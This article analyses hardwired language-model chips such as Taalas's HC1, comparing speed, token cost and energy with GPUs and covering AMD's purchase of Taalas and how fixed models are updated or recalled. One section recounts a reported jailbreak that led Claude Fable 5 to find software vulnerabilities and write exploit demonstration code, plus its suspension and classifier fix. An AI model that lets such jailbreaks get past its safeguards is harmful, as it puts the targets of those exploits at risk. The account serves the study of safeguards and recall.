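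Taalas has also quoted 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, on about 30 chips. Zuhair's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports this speed as already achieved, but The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a contractor for Taalas, labels it a simulation. The contractor is almost certainly right, because each of the 30 chips would have to hold 22 billion weights and the HC1 holds only eight billion. The only Taalas chip close to the required density was the next generation, which the company had announced but not made.

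### Fast programmable chips

Cerebras has for some time been the fastest programmable alternative for running Llama 3.1 8B, the HC1's model. Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, recorded 1,833 tokens a second in August 2024, when Cerebras advertised 1,800. Its rate in Taalas's 2026 chart was only slightly higher, at 1,981. Cerebras also advertised 450 tokens a second for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, a quarter of the speed for a model about nine times as large.

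Large models are difficult for Cerebras because each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes and exchanges data with other wafers at 150 gigabytes a second, which is too slow to load weights during a calculation. Cerebras therefore divides a large model's layers among several wafers, as Taalas planned to do with its cards. In May 2026, the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public service was gpt-oss, with 120 billion weights. Xie and colleagues note that larger models were available only as previews.

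OpenAI has taken a different approach with Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom to run language models. It stores weights in high-bandwidth memory, as a GPU does, but has a simpler path between that memory and the arithmetic units. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report over 700 tokens a second per user on DeepSeek R1 and about 1,400 on gpt-oss. On Kimi K2.5, another large open-weight model, Jalapeño produced nearly 700 tokens a second per user, while the next fastest chip in the comparison reached about 100.

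The tests used 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and staff from SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that published the article, watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory. They also confirmed that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models scored as well as they did on Nvidia chips. Shan and colleagues caution that the tests did not include the long, repeated exchanges of AI agents, and that Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. Volume production was due to build up during 2027.

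| Chip | Model | Tokens per second per user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 16,960 | Taalas's own test |
| HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 15,000 to 16,000 | Public chatbot, tried by CNX Software and heise online |
| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,936 to 1,981 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | Llama 3.1 8B | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | Llama 3.1 8B | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
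| Nvidia H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | about 230 | Nvidia |
| Jalapeño | gpt-oss | about 1,400 | OpenAI, with SemiAnalysis present |
| Jalapeño | DeepSeek R1 | over 700 | OpenAI, with SemiAnalysis present |
| About 30 Taalas chips | DeepSeek R1 | 12,000 | Simulation |

The HC1 is about 12 times as fast as Jalapeño running gpt-oss, but gpt-oss is much more capable than the HC1's model, Llama 3.1 8B. Programmable chips can run large mixture-of-experts models like gpt-oss quickly because $W$ in the decode formula counts only the weights the chip reads for the current token. The model has 120 billion weights but uses about five billion per token, fewer than Llama 3.1 8B.

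Programmable chips can also get several tokens from one reading of the weights through speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt, and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Jalapeño reached its speeds without this technique, so adding it may make the chip faster.

A hardwired chip could supply the guesses. In an online discussion started by the user dust42, another commenter suggests this would be an excellent use for Taalas's chips, even in a data centre already full of H200s. The two models would need to make similar predictions and preferably divide text into the same tokens, so the HC1 would work best with a larger Llama model. The gain would also be limited because the large model still has to check every guess at its own speed.

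### Many users at once

The speeds so far are for one user. An operator cares just as much about a chip's total output, and here GPUs do much better, because they can batch requests. With $b$ users in the batch, the memory limit on total output becomes

$$R \le \frac{b \cdot B}{W + b \cdot K}$$

The denominator includes the weights once, regardless of the number of users, plus a KV cache for each user. The following limits are for an H200 running Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights. They assume each conversation averages 1,500 tokens, as it would in Taalas's own test, and uses about 0.2 gigabytes of cache.

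| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 GB | 586 | 586 |
| 10 | 10 GB | 482 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 28 GB | 174 | 17,400 |
| 500 | 106 GB | 45 | 22,600 |

With 100 users, the GPU could in theory produce as much text in total as the HC1 does for one, but each user would receive it about a hundred times more slowly. Adding more users beyond that raises the total less and less, because the GPU spends most of its time reading their caches. The total cannot exceed $B/K$, or about 24,000 tokens a second, however large the batch.

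These are upper limits, but an older result suggests that a real H200 can come close to the HC1's output. A commenter in the discussion that dust42 opened cites Nvidia's figure of 12,000 tokens a second for an H200 running a Llama 2 model at 8 bits, and guesses that the test batched more than 100 requests. The commenter says the model has 12 billion weights, but the closest Llama 2 version has 13 billion. Assuming 13 billion, and speed inversely proportional to model size, the same GPU would produce about 19,500 tokens a second with an eight-billion-weight model. It might do better with Llama 3, whose cache is about a quarter the size of a comparable Llama 2 model's in Patel and Singh's table. But this estimate is extrapolated from an older model, not measured with Llama 3.1 8B on current software.

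Recent tests of larger models confirm that the trade-off is steep. In one Nvidia configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *Ultra high interactivity on Nvidia*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Each GPU served about 236 users at the slower setting, but at the faster one its output was too low for even one user, so several GPUs had to work together. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports 1,779 tokens a second per GPU when each user receives 50, or about 36 users per GPU.

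The HC1 avoids this trade-off. The Next Platform notes that the chip doesn't need to batch requests to respond quickly. Batching would save little because the chip has no weight reads to share among requests. Taalas's announcement gives only a per-user rate, about 17,000 tokens a second, so the chip's total output with many users is uncertain. If it handles one conversation at a time, the total is the same as the per-user rate. If it can work on a different conversation in each layer, as HNLPU would, the total could be much higher, although the conversations would have to share its small cache memory.

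A chip that handles one request at a time also makes the others wait. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait as

$$T_{\text{queue}} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, S$$

where $S$ is the average time to serve a request and $\rho$ is the fraction of time the chip is busy. An HC1 takes about 59 milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens. If it were busy 80 per cent of the time, a request would wait 0.24 seconds on average, four times as long as the writing itself. An operator could shorten the queue by leaving the chip idle more often or by adding more cards, but either would raise the cost of each answer.

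Some operators now use different chips for the two phases. In July 2026, AMD and Cerebras announced a combined system in which AMD's GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras's wafers generate the answers (AMD, 2026). AMD's later plan to put Taalas's technology alongside its GPUs suggests a similar division, though AMD has not described one in detail.

### When the speed is useful

In ordinary chat, most of this speed is wasted because people usually read more slowly than the model produces text. *AI baked into silicon* puts a fast reader at five tokens a second, but that is only about 225 words a minute, which is closer to an average reader's pace. Even someone reading twice as fast would be slower than a phone running an eight-billion-weight model at its limit of 21 tokens a second. A short wait for the first word therefore usually matters more than a high decode rate.

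People do notice the difference when they don't read every word. A programmer may wait for a whole file of code before running it. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of intermediate work that the user may never see. 5,000 such tokens delay the answer by 22 seconds at 230 tokens a second, and by 0.3 seconds at 17,000 tokens a second. The Kaitchup suggests using the extra speed for longer reasoning, or for several attempts from which the system picks the best. Either could improve the answers without making the user wait longer.

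For a voice assistant, starting to reply quickly matters more than generating tokens at a high rate. In conversation people usually reply within about a fifth of a second, but speech uses only three or four tokens a second. To start replying, the assistant has to recognise the words, process them and produce its first sentence. If that sentence has 20 tokens, the H200 writes it in 87 milliseconds, the HC1 in about 1 millisecond and the phone in about a second. The HC1 is 86 milliseconds faster than an unbatched GPU, which is noticeable but not much more than the time of a network trip. The improvement would be much larger on a phone, where a hardwired chip could run a model that is too slow for natural conversation when loaded from memory. It would also work without a connection.

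Robots have an even stronger reason to avoid the network, because a dropped connection can leave a moving machine without instructions. If a robot moving at one metre a second has to generate 30 tokens to choose its next action, it would travel 1.4 metres before it finished with a phone's memory, but about 2 millimetres with a chip as fast as the HC1. Many robots would gain less from a faster language model, because they use one only for planning and leave their fastest reactions to small, specialised programs.

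Software agents, which carry out long tasks by writing instructions, running tools and reading the results, seem to have the most to gain from faster output. NVIDIA, promoting its new Groq-based system, argues that speeds near 1,000 tokens a second per user take models beyond the pace of conversation. Gwern argues more broadly in *LLMs can be faster* that an AI no more intelligent than a person could still think much faster, since nothing in physics ties it to human speed. Such an agent could finish a long task before a human supervisor had read its first steps, and any automated monitor would have to keep up with it.

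Customers already pay for smaller gains. Xie and colleagues report that in April 2026 SemiAnalysis spent 80 per cent of its AI budget on the fast version of Claude Opus 4.6, which cost six times as much as the standard one. Anthropic advertised it as 2.5 times as fast, but its speed later fell to about 70 tokens a second, compared with 40 for the standard version. When the more capable Opus 4.7 appeared without a fast version, many SemiAnalysis engineers refused to switch. One firm's spending is weak evidence about the whole market, but its staff clearly valued output far faster than they could read.

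Time spent waiting for tools limits how much an agent gains from faster decoding. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, writes 500 tokens at each one, and then waits a second for a tool such as a search engine or a program test. At 230 tokens a second, the writing takes 217 seconds and the whole task takes 317. At 17,000 tokens a second, the writing takes 3 seconds and the whole task takes 103. A 74-fold increase in decode speed makes the agent about three times as fast.

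The HC1 couldn't run most such tasks anyway. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median input of 96,300 tokens, while the HC1's estimated limit is about 7,000. The 100-step agent would write seven times that limit, not counting its instructions and tool results. It could summarise or discard earlier work to save space, but would risk losing information it needed.

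## Cost, energy and who has a reason to buy

### The cost of a token

The owner of a chip pays for it once and spreads the price over every token it generates. Electricity comes on top, so the cost of one token is

$$c = \frac{D/n + U}{r \cdot u \cdot L} + e \cdot p$$

Here $D$ is the cost of designing the chip and making its masks, $n$ is the number of chips that share that cost, and $U$ is the cost of manufacturing and installing one chip. The chip generates $r$ tokens a second, is busy for a share $u$ of the time, and has a lifetime $L$. Each token takes energy $e$, which the owner buys at price $p$.

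Suppose a hardwired card costs 5,000 dollars in all, lasts a year, and generates 17,000 tokens a second for half of that time. It would produce about 268 billion tokens, so the card would cost just under 2 cents per million tokens. Electricity would add about 0.03 cents per million at 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate Liu and colleagues use. The 5,000 dollars is an assumption, because The Next Platform had no price for the HC1 when Taalas launched it.

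The same card would be far more expensive per token on one person's desk. Someone who uses 100,000 tokens a day would keep it busy for about six seconds each day. Over the year it would generate 36.5 million tokens, at a cost of 137 dollars per million.

Cloud services sell tokens from small models for very little. Around March 2026, *Hardwired* put Groq's price for Llama 3.1 8B at 6 cents per million tokens and the cost of comparable models on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at roughly 2 cents. Taalas claimed 0.75 cents for the HC1. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since Groq's is a selling price and the other two seem to be production costs.

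Taalas's figure of 0.75 cents per million tokens is possible if its cards are cheap or rarely idle. If a card runs half the time for one year, that rate allows about 2,000 dollars for the card and its electricity, or about 4,000 dollars if it runs constantly.

At Groq's price, the person who uses 100,000 tokens a day would pay 2.19 dollars a year. A user-held chip that lasted five years would have to cost less than 11 dollars to compete on price alone. A data centre can share one card among thousands of such people, which explains why Taalas aimed its first chip at data centres.

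### Design costs and the number of chips

The Next Platform reports that Taalas spent 30 million dollars on research and development before the launch. That is 3,000 dollars per card if spread over 10,000 cards, which would fit within the example's 5,000 dollars, but 30,000 dollars per card if spread over only 1,000.

The HC1's speed makes its development cost harder to recover, because a fast chip can meet a large demand with few copies. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) cites AMD's figure of more than 35 trillion tokens consumed each month, but doesn't specify which services it covers. Fewer than 1,600 HC1s, each busy half the time, could generate 35 trillion tokens a month. If those cards lasted a year and had to recover the whole 30 million dollars, development alone would add about 7 cents to the cost of each million tokens, which is more than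 Groq charges.

The Next Platform suggests that a customer might order a few hundred thousand to a few million chips. Orders of that size make more sense for large models that need dozens of chips per copy, or for chips inside consumer products, because 300,000 HC1s running half the time would generate about 190 times the number of tokens in AMD's figure.

Later models should be much cheaper to put on a chip than the first, because the manufacturer replaces only the masks that carry the weights. Liu and colleagues estimate that the masks for new weights would cost 36.9 million dollars for HNLPU, their 16-chip design for gpt-oss 120B. Each chip needs about ten customised masks, so each mask would cost roughly 230,000 dollars. Taalas changes two metal layers, so at that price its masks might cost around half a million dollars per model if each layer needs one mask. This estimate is rough because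 Taalas's HC1 chip uses an older manufacturing process than HNLPU's.

Taalas's claimed 0.75 cents per million tokens is 1.25 cents less than the 2 cents on Blackwell. At that saving, an operator would recover $500,000 after 40 trillion tokens, or slightly more than a month of the demand AMD cites. Recovering the original $30 million would take nearly six years, so a company that makes hardwired chips needs to reuse its design for many models.

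Paresh Kharya of Taalas told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as having it built into a reasonable volume of chips. At that ratio, the chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million, which is believable. The ratio can't hold for small models. If training cost $5 million, the chips would have to cost $50,000, less than the estimated price of a single mask.

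Liu and colleagues have also estimated what their method would cost for models of different sizes:

| Model | Weights | Initial cost, million dollars | Million dollars per billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 38 | 4.8 |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 69 | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 184 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 353 | 0.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 462 | 0.5 |

Small models cost more per weight because even a single chip needs a complete set of masks, which costs about 30 million dollars in a 5-nanometre process. For gpt-oss, masks account for 64.6 million of the 184 million dollar cost. The rest pays for wafers, testing, packaging, design tools, licensed circuits and engineering services. Replacing the weights later would cost 44.3 million dollars.

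### Comparing costs with a busy GPU

A hardwired chip's cost advantage looks largest when it is compared with a GPU that serves one person at a time. Suppose an H200 costs 30,000 dollars, lasts three years and is busy half the time. At 230 tokens a second, a million tokens cost about 2.76 dollars, almost 150 times as much as on the 5,000-dollar hardwired card. With 100 users in a batch, the H200's theoretical limit is 17,400 tokens a second, which would lower the cost to 3.6 cents per million tokens, about twice the hardwired card's cost.

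The lifetimes in this example favour the GPU, which can switch to newer models. If the hardwired card also stayed useful for three years, its cost would fall to about 0.6 cents. The GPU's figure also leaves out the server around it, while the card's 5,000 dollars includes everything. A real GPU would fall somewhat short of its theoretical limit too.

The published economic case for HNLPU depends even more on the baseline. Liu and colleagues compare a rack of eight HNLPU systems with 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs over three years. They estimate that the GPU cluster would cost $530.4 million and HNLPU $186.2 million, or $274.8 million with new weights every year. After adjusting for the rack's higher output, they find that HNLPU produces 12.65 times as many tokens per dollar without updates and 8.57 times as many with them.

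These ratios are based on a measured rate of 45 tokens a second for each H100, which is very low for gpt-oss. The model uses about five billion weights for each token. At 4 bits each, they take up 2.5 gigabytes, and the H100's memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second. The theoretical limit for a single user is therefore about 1,340 tokens a second, and batching could raise the total.

HNLPU would lose its cost advantage if each H100 produced about 570 tokens a second, or about 390 with annual updates. SemiAnalysis reported 1,779 tokens a second per GPU for DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, although on the newer B300. If an H100 reached 2,000 with gpt-oss, HNLPU would cost about 3.5 times as much per token as the GPU cluster.

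The comparison also seems to credit HNLPU with the output of a full rack of eight systems, although Liu and colleagues state that they assumed the fabrication of only one. Using one system's output would reduce the 12.65-fold advantage to about 1.6-fold. They are right that making more systems would spread the design cost further, so HNLPU could still be economical for a service with enormous demand. But eight systems already generate two million tokens a second, and the operator would have to sell most of those tokens.

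### Energy per token

A chip's energy per token is its power divided by its token rate. The HC1 card draws about 200 watts at 17,000 tokens a second, or about 12 millijoules per token. A server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts, or about 15 millijoules per token if all the cards run at full speed.

The following table compares the HC1 with an H200 at its maximum power of 700 watts. The phone's power draw of 5 watts is an assumption. TOM's model has two billion weights, while the models in the other rows have eight billion.

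| Arrangement | Power | Tokens per second | Energy per token | Compared with the HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 card | 200 W | 17,000 | 12 mJ | 1 |
| H200, one user | 700 W | 230 | 3,000 mJ | 260 times as much |
| H200, 100 users, theoretical limit | 700 W | 17,400 | 40 mJ | 3.4 times |
| H200, 500 users, theoretical limit | 700 W | 22,600 | 31 mJ | 2.6 times |
| Loaded model on a phone, theoretical limit | 5 W | 21 | 240 mJ | 20 times |
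| TOM, simulated | 5.3 W | 3,306 | 1.6 mJ | about a seventh |

The HC1's energy advantage shrinks from 260-fold to about threefold when the GPU has enough users. *Hardwired* estimates that AI accelerators spend about 90 per cent of their energy on moving data, and suggests that hardwiring could remove that share. But when a GPU serves 100 users in a batch, each reading of the weights already serves all of them, so hardwiring saves less energy.

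Each HNLPU chip would draw 308 watts. The rewritable memory that holds the conversation would use 28 per cent of this, the connection to external memory 20 per cent, and communication between chips 16 per cent. Together, these three would use well over twice as much power as the hardwired weights.

HNLPU's energy advantage is more robust than its cost advantage. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that HNLPU uses 28 millijoules per token and the H100 uses 29 joules, about a thousand times as much. If the H100 ran at 2,000 tokens a second instead of 45, it would still use about 0.65 joules per token, 23 times as much as HNLPU. But saving energy has little effect on the budget, because electricity accounts for less than 9 per cent of the GPU cluster's three-year cost. It matters more to an operator whose site can't get more power.

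In a phone, energy use matters because it drains the battery. A phone running a loaded model uses less energy per token than a GPU serving one user, but about six times as much as a GPU serving 100. Generating 100,000 tokens this way would take 6.6 watt-hours, a third or more of a typical phone's battery. TOM would need less than 0.05 watt-hours for the same number of tokens, though it runs a smaller model. A device maker could therefore value hardwiring for battery life even if it never saved customers money on tokens.

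### Ten times less power and twenty times cheaper to build

Taalas claimed at launch that the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of existing systems and costs a twentieth as much to build. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) repeats the power claim as a comparison with the H200, along with a claim of 73 times the speed. Together, those two figures would mean 730 times less energy per token. But an H200 draws at most 700 watts and the HC1 about 200, a ratio of 3.5, so at 73 times the speed the HC1 would use about 260 times less energy per token.

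Liu and colleagues put the power draw of a Cerebras machine at 23 kilowatts, about nine times that of a server with ten HC1 cards. Taalas might have had this comparison in mind when it claimed a tenfold difference.

The claim about building costs is plausible if it covers only manufacturing. A standard silicon wafer has room for at most about 63 chips of the HC1's size. If the wafer costs 10,000 dollars, each chip costs about 160 dollars before testing, packaging and losses to defects. Liu and colleagues price an H100 at 30,000 dollars. A twentieth of that is 1,500 dollars, which leaves ample room for the HC1's circuit board and other parts. But the 30,000 dollars is a selling price that includes Nvidia's profit and development costs, and a buyer of the HC1 would likewise pay for Taalas's.

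### Memory prices

The HC1 needs no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Hardwired* notes that a shortage of HBM has constrained the industry for two years. In the cost formula, a rise in memory prices increases $U$ for a GPU but not for the HC1. If memory accounted for a fifth of the price of a 30,000-dollar H200, doubling the price of memory would add 6,000 dollars and raise the cost of a million batched tokens from 3.6 to about 4.4 cents. This increase would help Taalas, but far less than keeping its cards busy would.

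The benefit is smaller for chips that use external memory for long conversations. HNLPU has HBM beside every chip, and AMD intends to use Taalas's technology together with GPUs that contain HBM. *Hardwired* also suggests that specialised chips could ease the shortage by taking over work from GPUs. Memory would then become cheaper, and so would the GPUs that compete with hardwired chips.

For small devices, memory would have to become extremely expensive before hardwiring saved money on storage alone. Eight billion 4-bit weights take up 4 gigabytes. At 160 dollars for a chip of the HC1's size, the break-even price is 40 dollars a gigabyte, many times what phone memory has normally cost. TOM would break even at a lower price, roughly 22 dollars a gigabyte, because at the same wafer price its 57 square millimetres would cost about 9 dollars and replace 0.4 gigabytes. The comparison slightly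 undervalues both chips, because they also do the arithmetic.

### Who might buy

The most obvious buyer is a data-centre operator that runs one model at high volume for a long time. The Next Platform speculates that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could order chips for their own models. It also notes that users grow attached to particular models and complained when OpenAI moved them to GPT-5. *Hardwired* notes that companies often stay with one version for months or years after testing it and building applications around it.

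Such an operator would probably still want GPUs. Demand for a model rises and falls during the day, and when demand drops, a GPU can switch to other work while a hardwired card sits idle. The operator could buy enough hardwired cards to meet the minimum demand and use GPUs for the peaks. This would keep $u$ high for both.

A device maker would decide differently, because it sells a product rather than tokens. Its main problem is sales volume. Liu and colleagues estimate the design cost for an eight-billion-weight model at 38 million dollars, which is about 4 dollars per phone for a company that sells 10 million phones but 380 dollars per device for one that sells 100,000 medical monitors. Hearing aids and specialised instruments may therefore have to share a standard chip with other products. Buyers who care about privacy might accept a higher price.

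Ships, mines and remote clinics can't use the cloud when they have no connection, so its low token price doesn't matter to them. Instead of buying a hardwired chip, they can load a model onto a laptop or a small server. If they already own the computer, this adds almost nothing to the cost, and they can replace the model later. A hardwired chip would be worth buying where speed or battery life matters enough, as it might in a robot that works underground.

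Some governments want AI that a foreign provider cannot switch off. A hardwired chip inside the country would keep working if a foreign company withdrew its service, but so would a GPU running an open-weight model. With hardwired chips, the government would also have to order new ones from a chip factory for every new model. The HC1 is made in Taiwan, and its designer now belongs to an American company. In its announcement of the Taalas agreement, AMD (2026) lists export regulations and import tariffs among the risks to its business.

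With HNLPU's design, a country could in principle reduce this dependence by importing wafers with the lower layers finished and printing only the coarser layers that carry the weights. It would still depend on a foreign factory for the wafers, but it could stockpile them.

### AMD's purchase

AMD announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and that it would pair Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs. According to *AMD-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment website, AMD announced on 17 November that the purchase was complete.

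AMD has not published the price of its Taalas acquisition. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* reports up to 2.9 billion dollars, of which 1.4 billion depends on unspecified conditions. Capital.ro's *AMD cumpără Taalas pentru 2,9 miliarde de dolari* gives a similar total and reports that Taalas had raised about 220 million from investors. Even without the conditional part, AMD would be paying about 50 times what Taalas had spent on development by the time of its launch.

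The price suggests that AMD takes the technology seriously but does not show that AMD will sell hardwired models. *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD has no plan to replace its GPUs with model-specific chips. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July that no single kind of chip suits every purpose. According to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*, she still expected GPUs to make up most of the market because they can run newly developed models.

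The analyst firm Futurum doubts that the HC1 line will continue in its present form. Futurum's Brendan Burke thinks AMD mainly wanted the founders, who are former AMD employees, and their process for turning a finished model into a chip in about two months. He expects AMD to use their expertise and process to adapt chips to large customers' needs, as it did in designing a custom GPU with Meta. The result could be a fully hardwired chip or a GPU with one hardwired section.

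Burke's forecast is informed speculation. Futurum works for technology companies, including some mentioned in the article, and discloses that it used AI to help write the piece. But AMD has said nothing that contradicts him. *AMD-Aktie* notes that AMD has not forecast any revenue from the technology. AMD also has less reason to sell a chip that competes with GPUs than Taalas would have as an independent company, because AMD earns money from GPUs.

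## Updating, correcting and withdrawing a fixed model

The two-month process that Burke thinks AMD was buying is also the only way to correct a hardwired model's weights. A factory has to make a new version of the chip, called a respin, and someone has to replace the old chip with it. Until then, the owner can change only what surrounds the weights.

### What can still change

The system prompt is the easiest thing to change. It consists of instructions that the operator or device maker puts before every conversation. A new instruction, such as to avoid a topic or refer medical questions to a doctor, takes effect with the next conversation. But the model follows the system prompt only as reliably as its training allows. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, work by making the model disregard these instructions.

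Retrieved documents are the best way to correct outdated facts. Software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and copies them into the prompt, so the model can answer from them instead of from its training. The passages leave less space for the conversation. Three passages of 500 tokens each would fill about a fifth of the HC1's estimated limit of 7,000 tokens.

An adapter can change behaviour more deeply than a prompt because it corrects the output of every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, adapters 16 numbers wide on all the main weight tables contain about 42 million numbers, or 84 megabytes at 16 bits each. On the HC1, they would take up memory that could otherwise hold roughly 640 tokens of conversation. Bajic doesn't give a maximum adapter size. An adapter could probably teach the model to refuse a kind of request it used to answer, but an attacker could also alter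 the memory that holds it.

Operators can also place a filter outside the model, usually a classifier. This is a smaller AI system that reads prompts and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The flaw remains in the main model, but users cannot exploit it as long as the classifier detects their attempts.

| What changes | What it can repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tone, forbidden topics, standing warnings | Flaws that users can reach by getting around instructions |
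| Retrieved documents | Missing or outdated facts | Poor reasoning and unsafe behaviour |
| Adapter | Refusals, style, a narrow skill | Lack of general ability |
| Outside filter | Known kinds of dangerous prompt or answer | Anything the filter doesn't recognise |
| The card or device itself | Anything a better model can repair | Old chips that nobody has replaced |

An operator can make all these changes in its own data centre. On a device the user holds, the first four require rewritable storage and a way to deliver the update, so a hearing aid that never connects to anything cannot receive any of them.

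### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

An operator can do a lot without changing a model's weights, as a case from June 2026 shows. On 9 June, the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

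The order to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute that evening. The last reply came just before 9:58 and the first error message at 9:59. For this one user, the withdrawal took effect 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order.

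Access returned on 1 July, about 18 days later. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) notes that Anthropic left the core model unchanged and added a classifier to detect the reported jailbreak. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The 18 days included a review of the evidence with the government, so training the classifier may have taken much less time.

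Anthropic disputed that the flaw justified a suspension. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. The company had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the problem would be more serious for fixed models because each recall would cost much more.

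Anthropic could have taken the same steps if Fable 5 had been hardwired into chips in its own data centres, because every prompt would still have passed through servers that the company controlled. It could have switched off the service, put a classifier in front of the chips and sent blocked requests to another model on GPUs. If Fable 5 had been in chips inside customers' devices, an export order could have stopped further sales, but devices already abroad would probably have kept working, which customers who lost access for 18 days might consider an advantage.

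### From hours to months

Stopping a model, filtering it and correcting its weights take different amounts of time:

| Arrangement | Stop the model | Add a filter | Replace the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded model in the cloud | Hours | Days or weeks | As soon as corrected weights are ready |
| Hardwired model in the cloud | Hours | Days or weeks | About two months, then new cards |
| Loaded model on a device | When the device next connects, if the maker built in a way to do it | With a software update | With a software update |
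| Hardwired model on a device | When the device next connects, if the maker built in a way to do it | With a software update, if the device accepts one | About two months, then a new device or chip |

The two-month figure comes from Taalas. The Next Platform describes it as the time from receiving a model's weights to having cards that run it. It doesn't include the time needed to find the flaw, train and test a correction, or deliver the cards. A corrected version of a model already on the chip should be the easiest case, since its weight tables have the same dimensions.

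There is little outside evidence that the process is this fast, since the second model Taalas promised does not seem to have reached customers. Willison guessed at launch that the company had quite a long lead time for new models.

Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million smart speakers and then learns that a certain way of asking about a child's medicine makes the model recommend a dangerous dose. If the speakers send their questions to a cloud service, the operator can block such questions for everyone within hours, whether the model runs on GPUs or hardwired cards. It can later load corrected weights if the model runs on GPUs or, if the model is hardwired, send questions about medicine to a GPU model until new cards arrive.

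If each speaker had a loaded model, the manufacturer would have to send out a million updates. Full sets of weights, at 4 gigabytes each, would total 4 petabytes of downloads, while 84-megabyte adapters would total 84 terabytes. Speakers that were switched off or offline would keep the flaw until they next connected. People who had downloaded an open-weight model onto a laptop would have to hear about the problem and install the corrected version themselves.

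If the model is hardwired into the speakers, the manufacturer can still send a new system prompt, filter or adapter to those that accept updates. This would be about as fast as updating a loaded model, and might be enough for a flaw as specific as this one. If the speakers can't accept updates, the manufacturer has to recall them. If the first new chips were ready after two months and the manufacturer then replaced 50,000 speakers a week, the whole recall would take more than six months, even if every owner responded.

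Nobody can copy a hardwired chip like a file, which is one advantage in a recall. *AI baked into silicon* notes that misusing such a model requires a physical chip. The manufacturer therefore knows how many flawed chips it made, and the number in circulation can only fall as owners return or discard them. A flawed open-weight model, however, can keep spreading after its developer has withdrawn it.

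The manufacturer also has to decide when a flaw is serious enough for a recall. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easily others could discover them. A jailbreak of the HC1 would probably score low on capability, because anyone can already download Llama 3.1 8B and alter it. Ease of discovery is more worrying for a fixed model, because once someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the bare chip, it will keep working on every chip of that version unless the surrounding software blocks it.

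Phones already have a comparable problem, because the first program a phone runs when it starts is fixed in the chip at the factory, in memory called the boot ROM. In 2019, a security researcher published a flaw in the boot ROM of iPhone models released from 2011 to 2017. Later chips did not have the flaw, but Apple could not remove it from existing phones with a software update. Those phones remained usable because an attacker needed to connect a cable to the phone, and other protections still made it harder to read the owner's data.

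Chip designers limit this risk by keeping the fixed program small and leaving everything else rewritable. A boot ROM usually holds less than a megabyte, which engineers can check line by line. Some chips also have a small patch memory that can replace a few faulty instructions in the ROM. A hardwired model has gigabytes of fixed numbers, and nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading them. Its adapter memory works somewhat like a patch memory, but developers have to train a correction and can't be sure it covers every case.

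### How long a model stays useful

Even without a dangerous flaw, a fixed model eventually falls behind newer ones. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its index of model capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. A two-month respin takes slightly longer, so a model that led the index when the respin began would usually have lost the lead by the time the cards were ready.

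The Next Platform argued in February 2026 that the time between major model releases was lengthening. This claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count, unless it refers to successive releases by a single company. A buyer might care more about a single company's release schedule, since firms that have tested one model don't switch whenever a competitor releases a better one.

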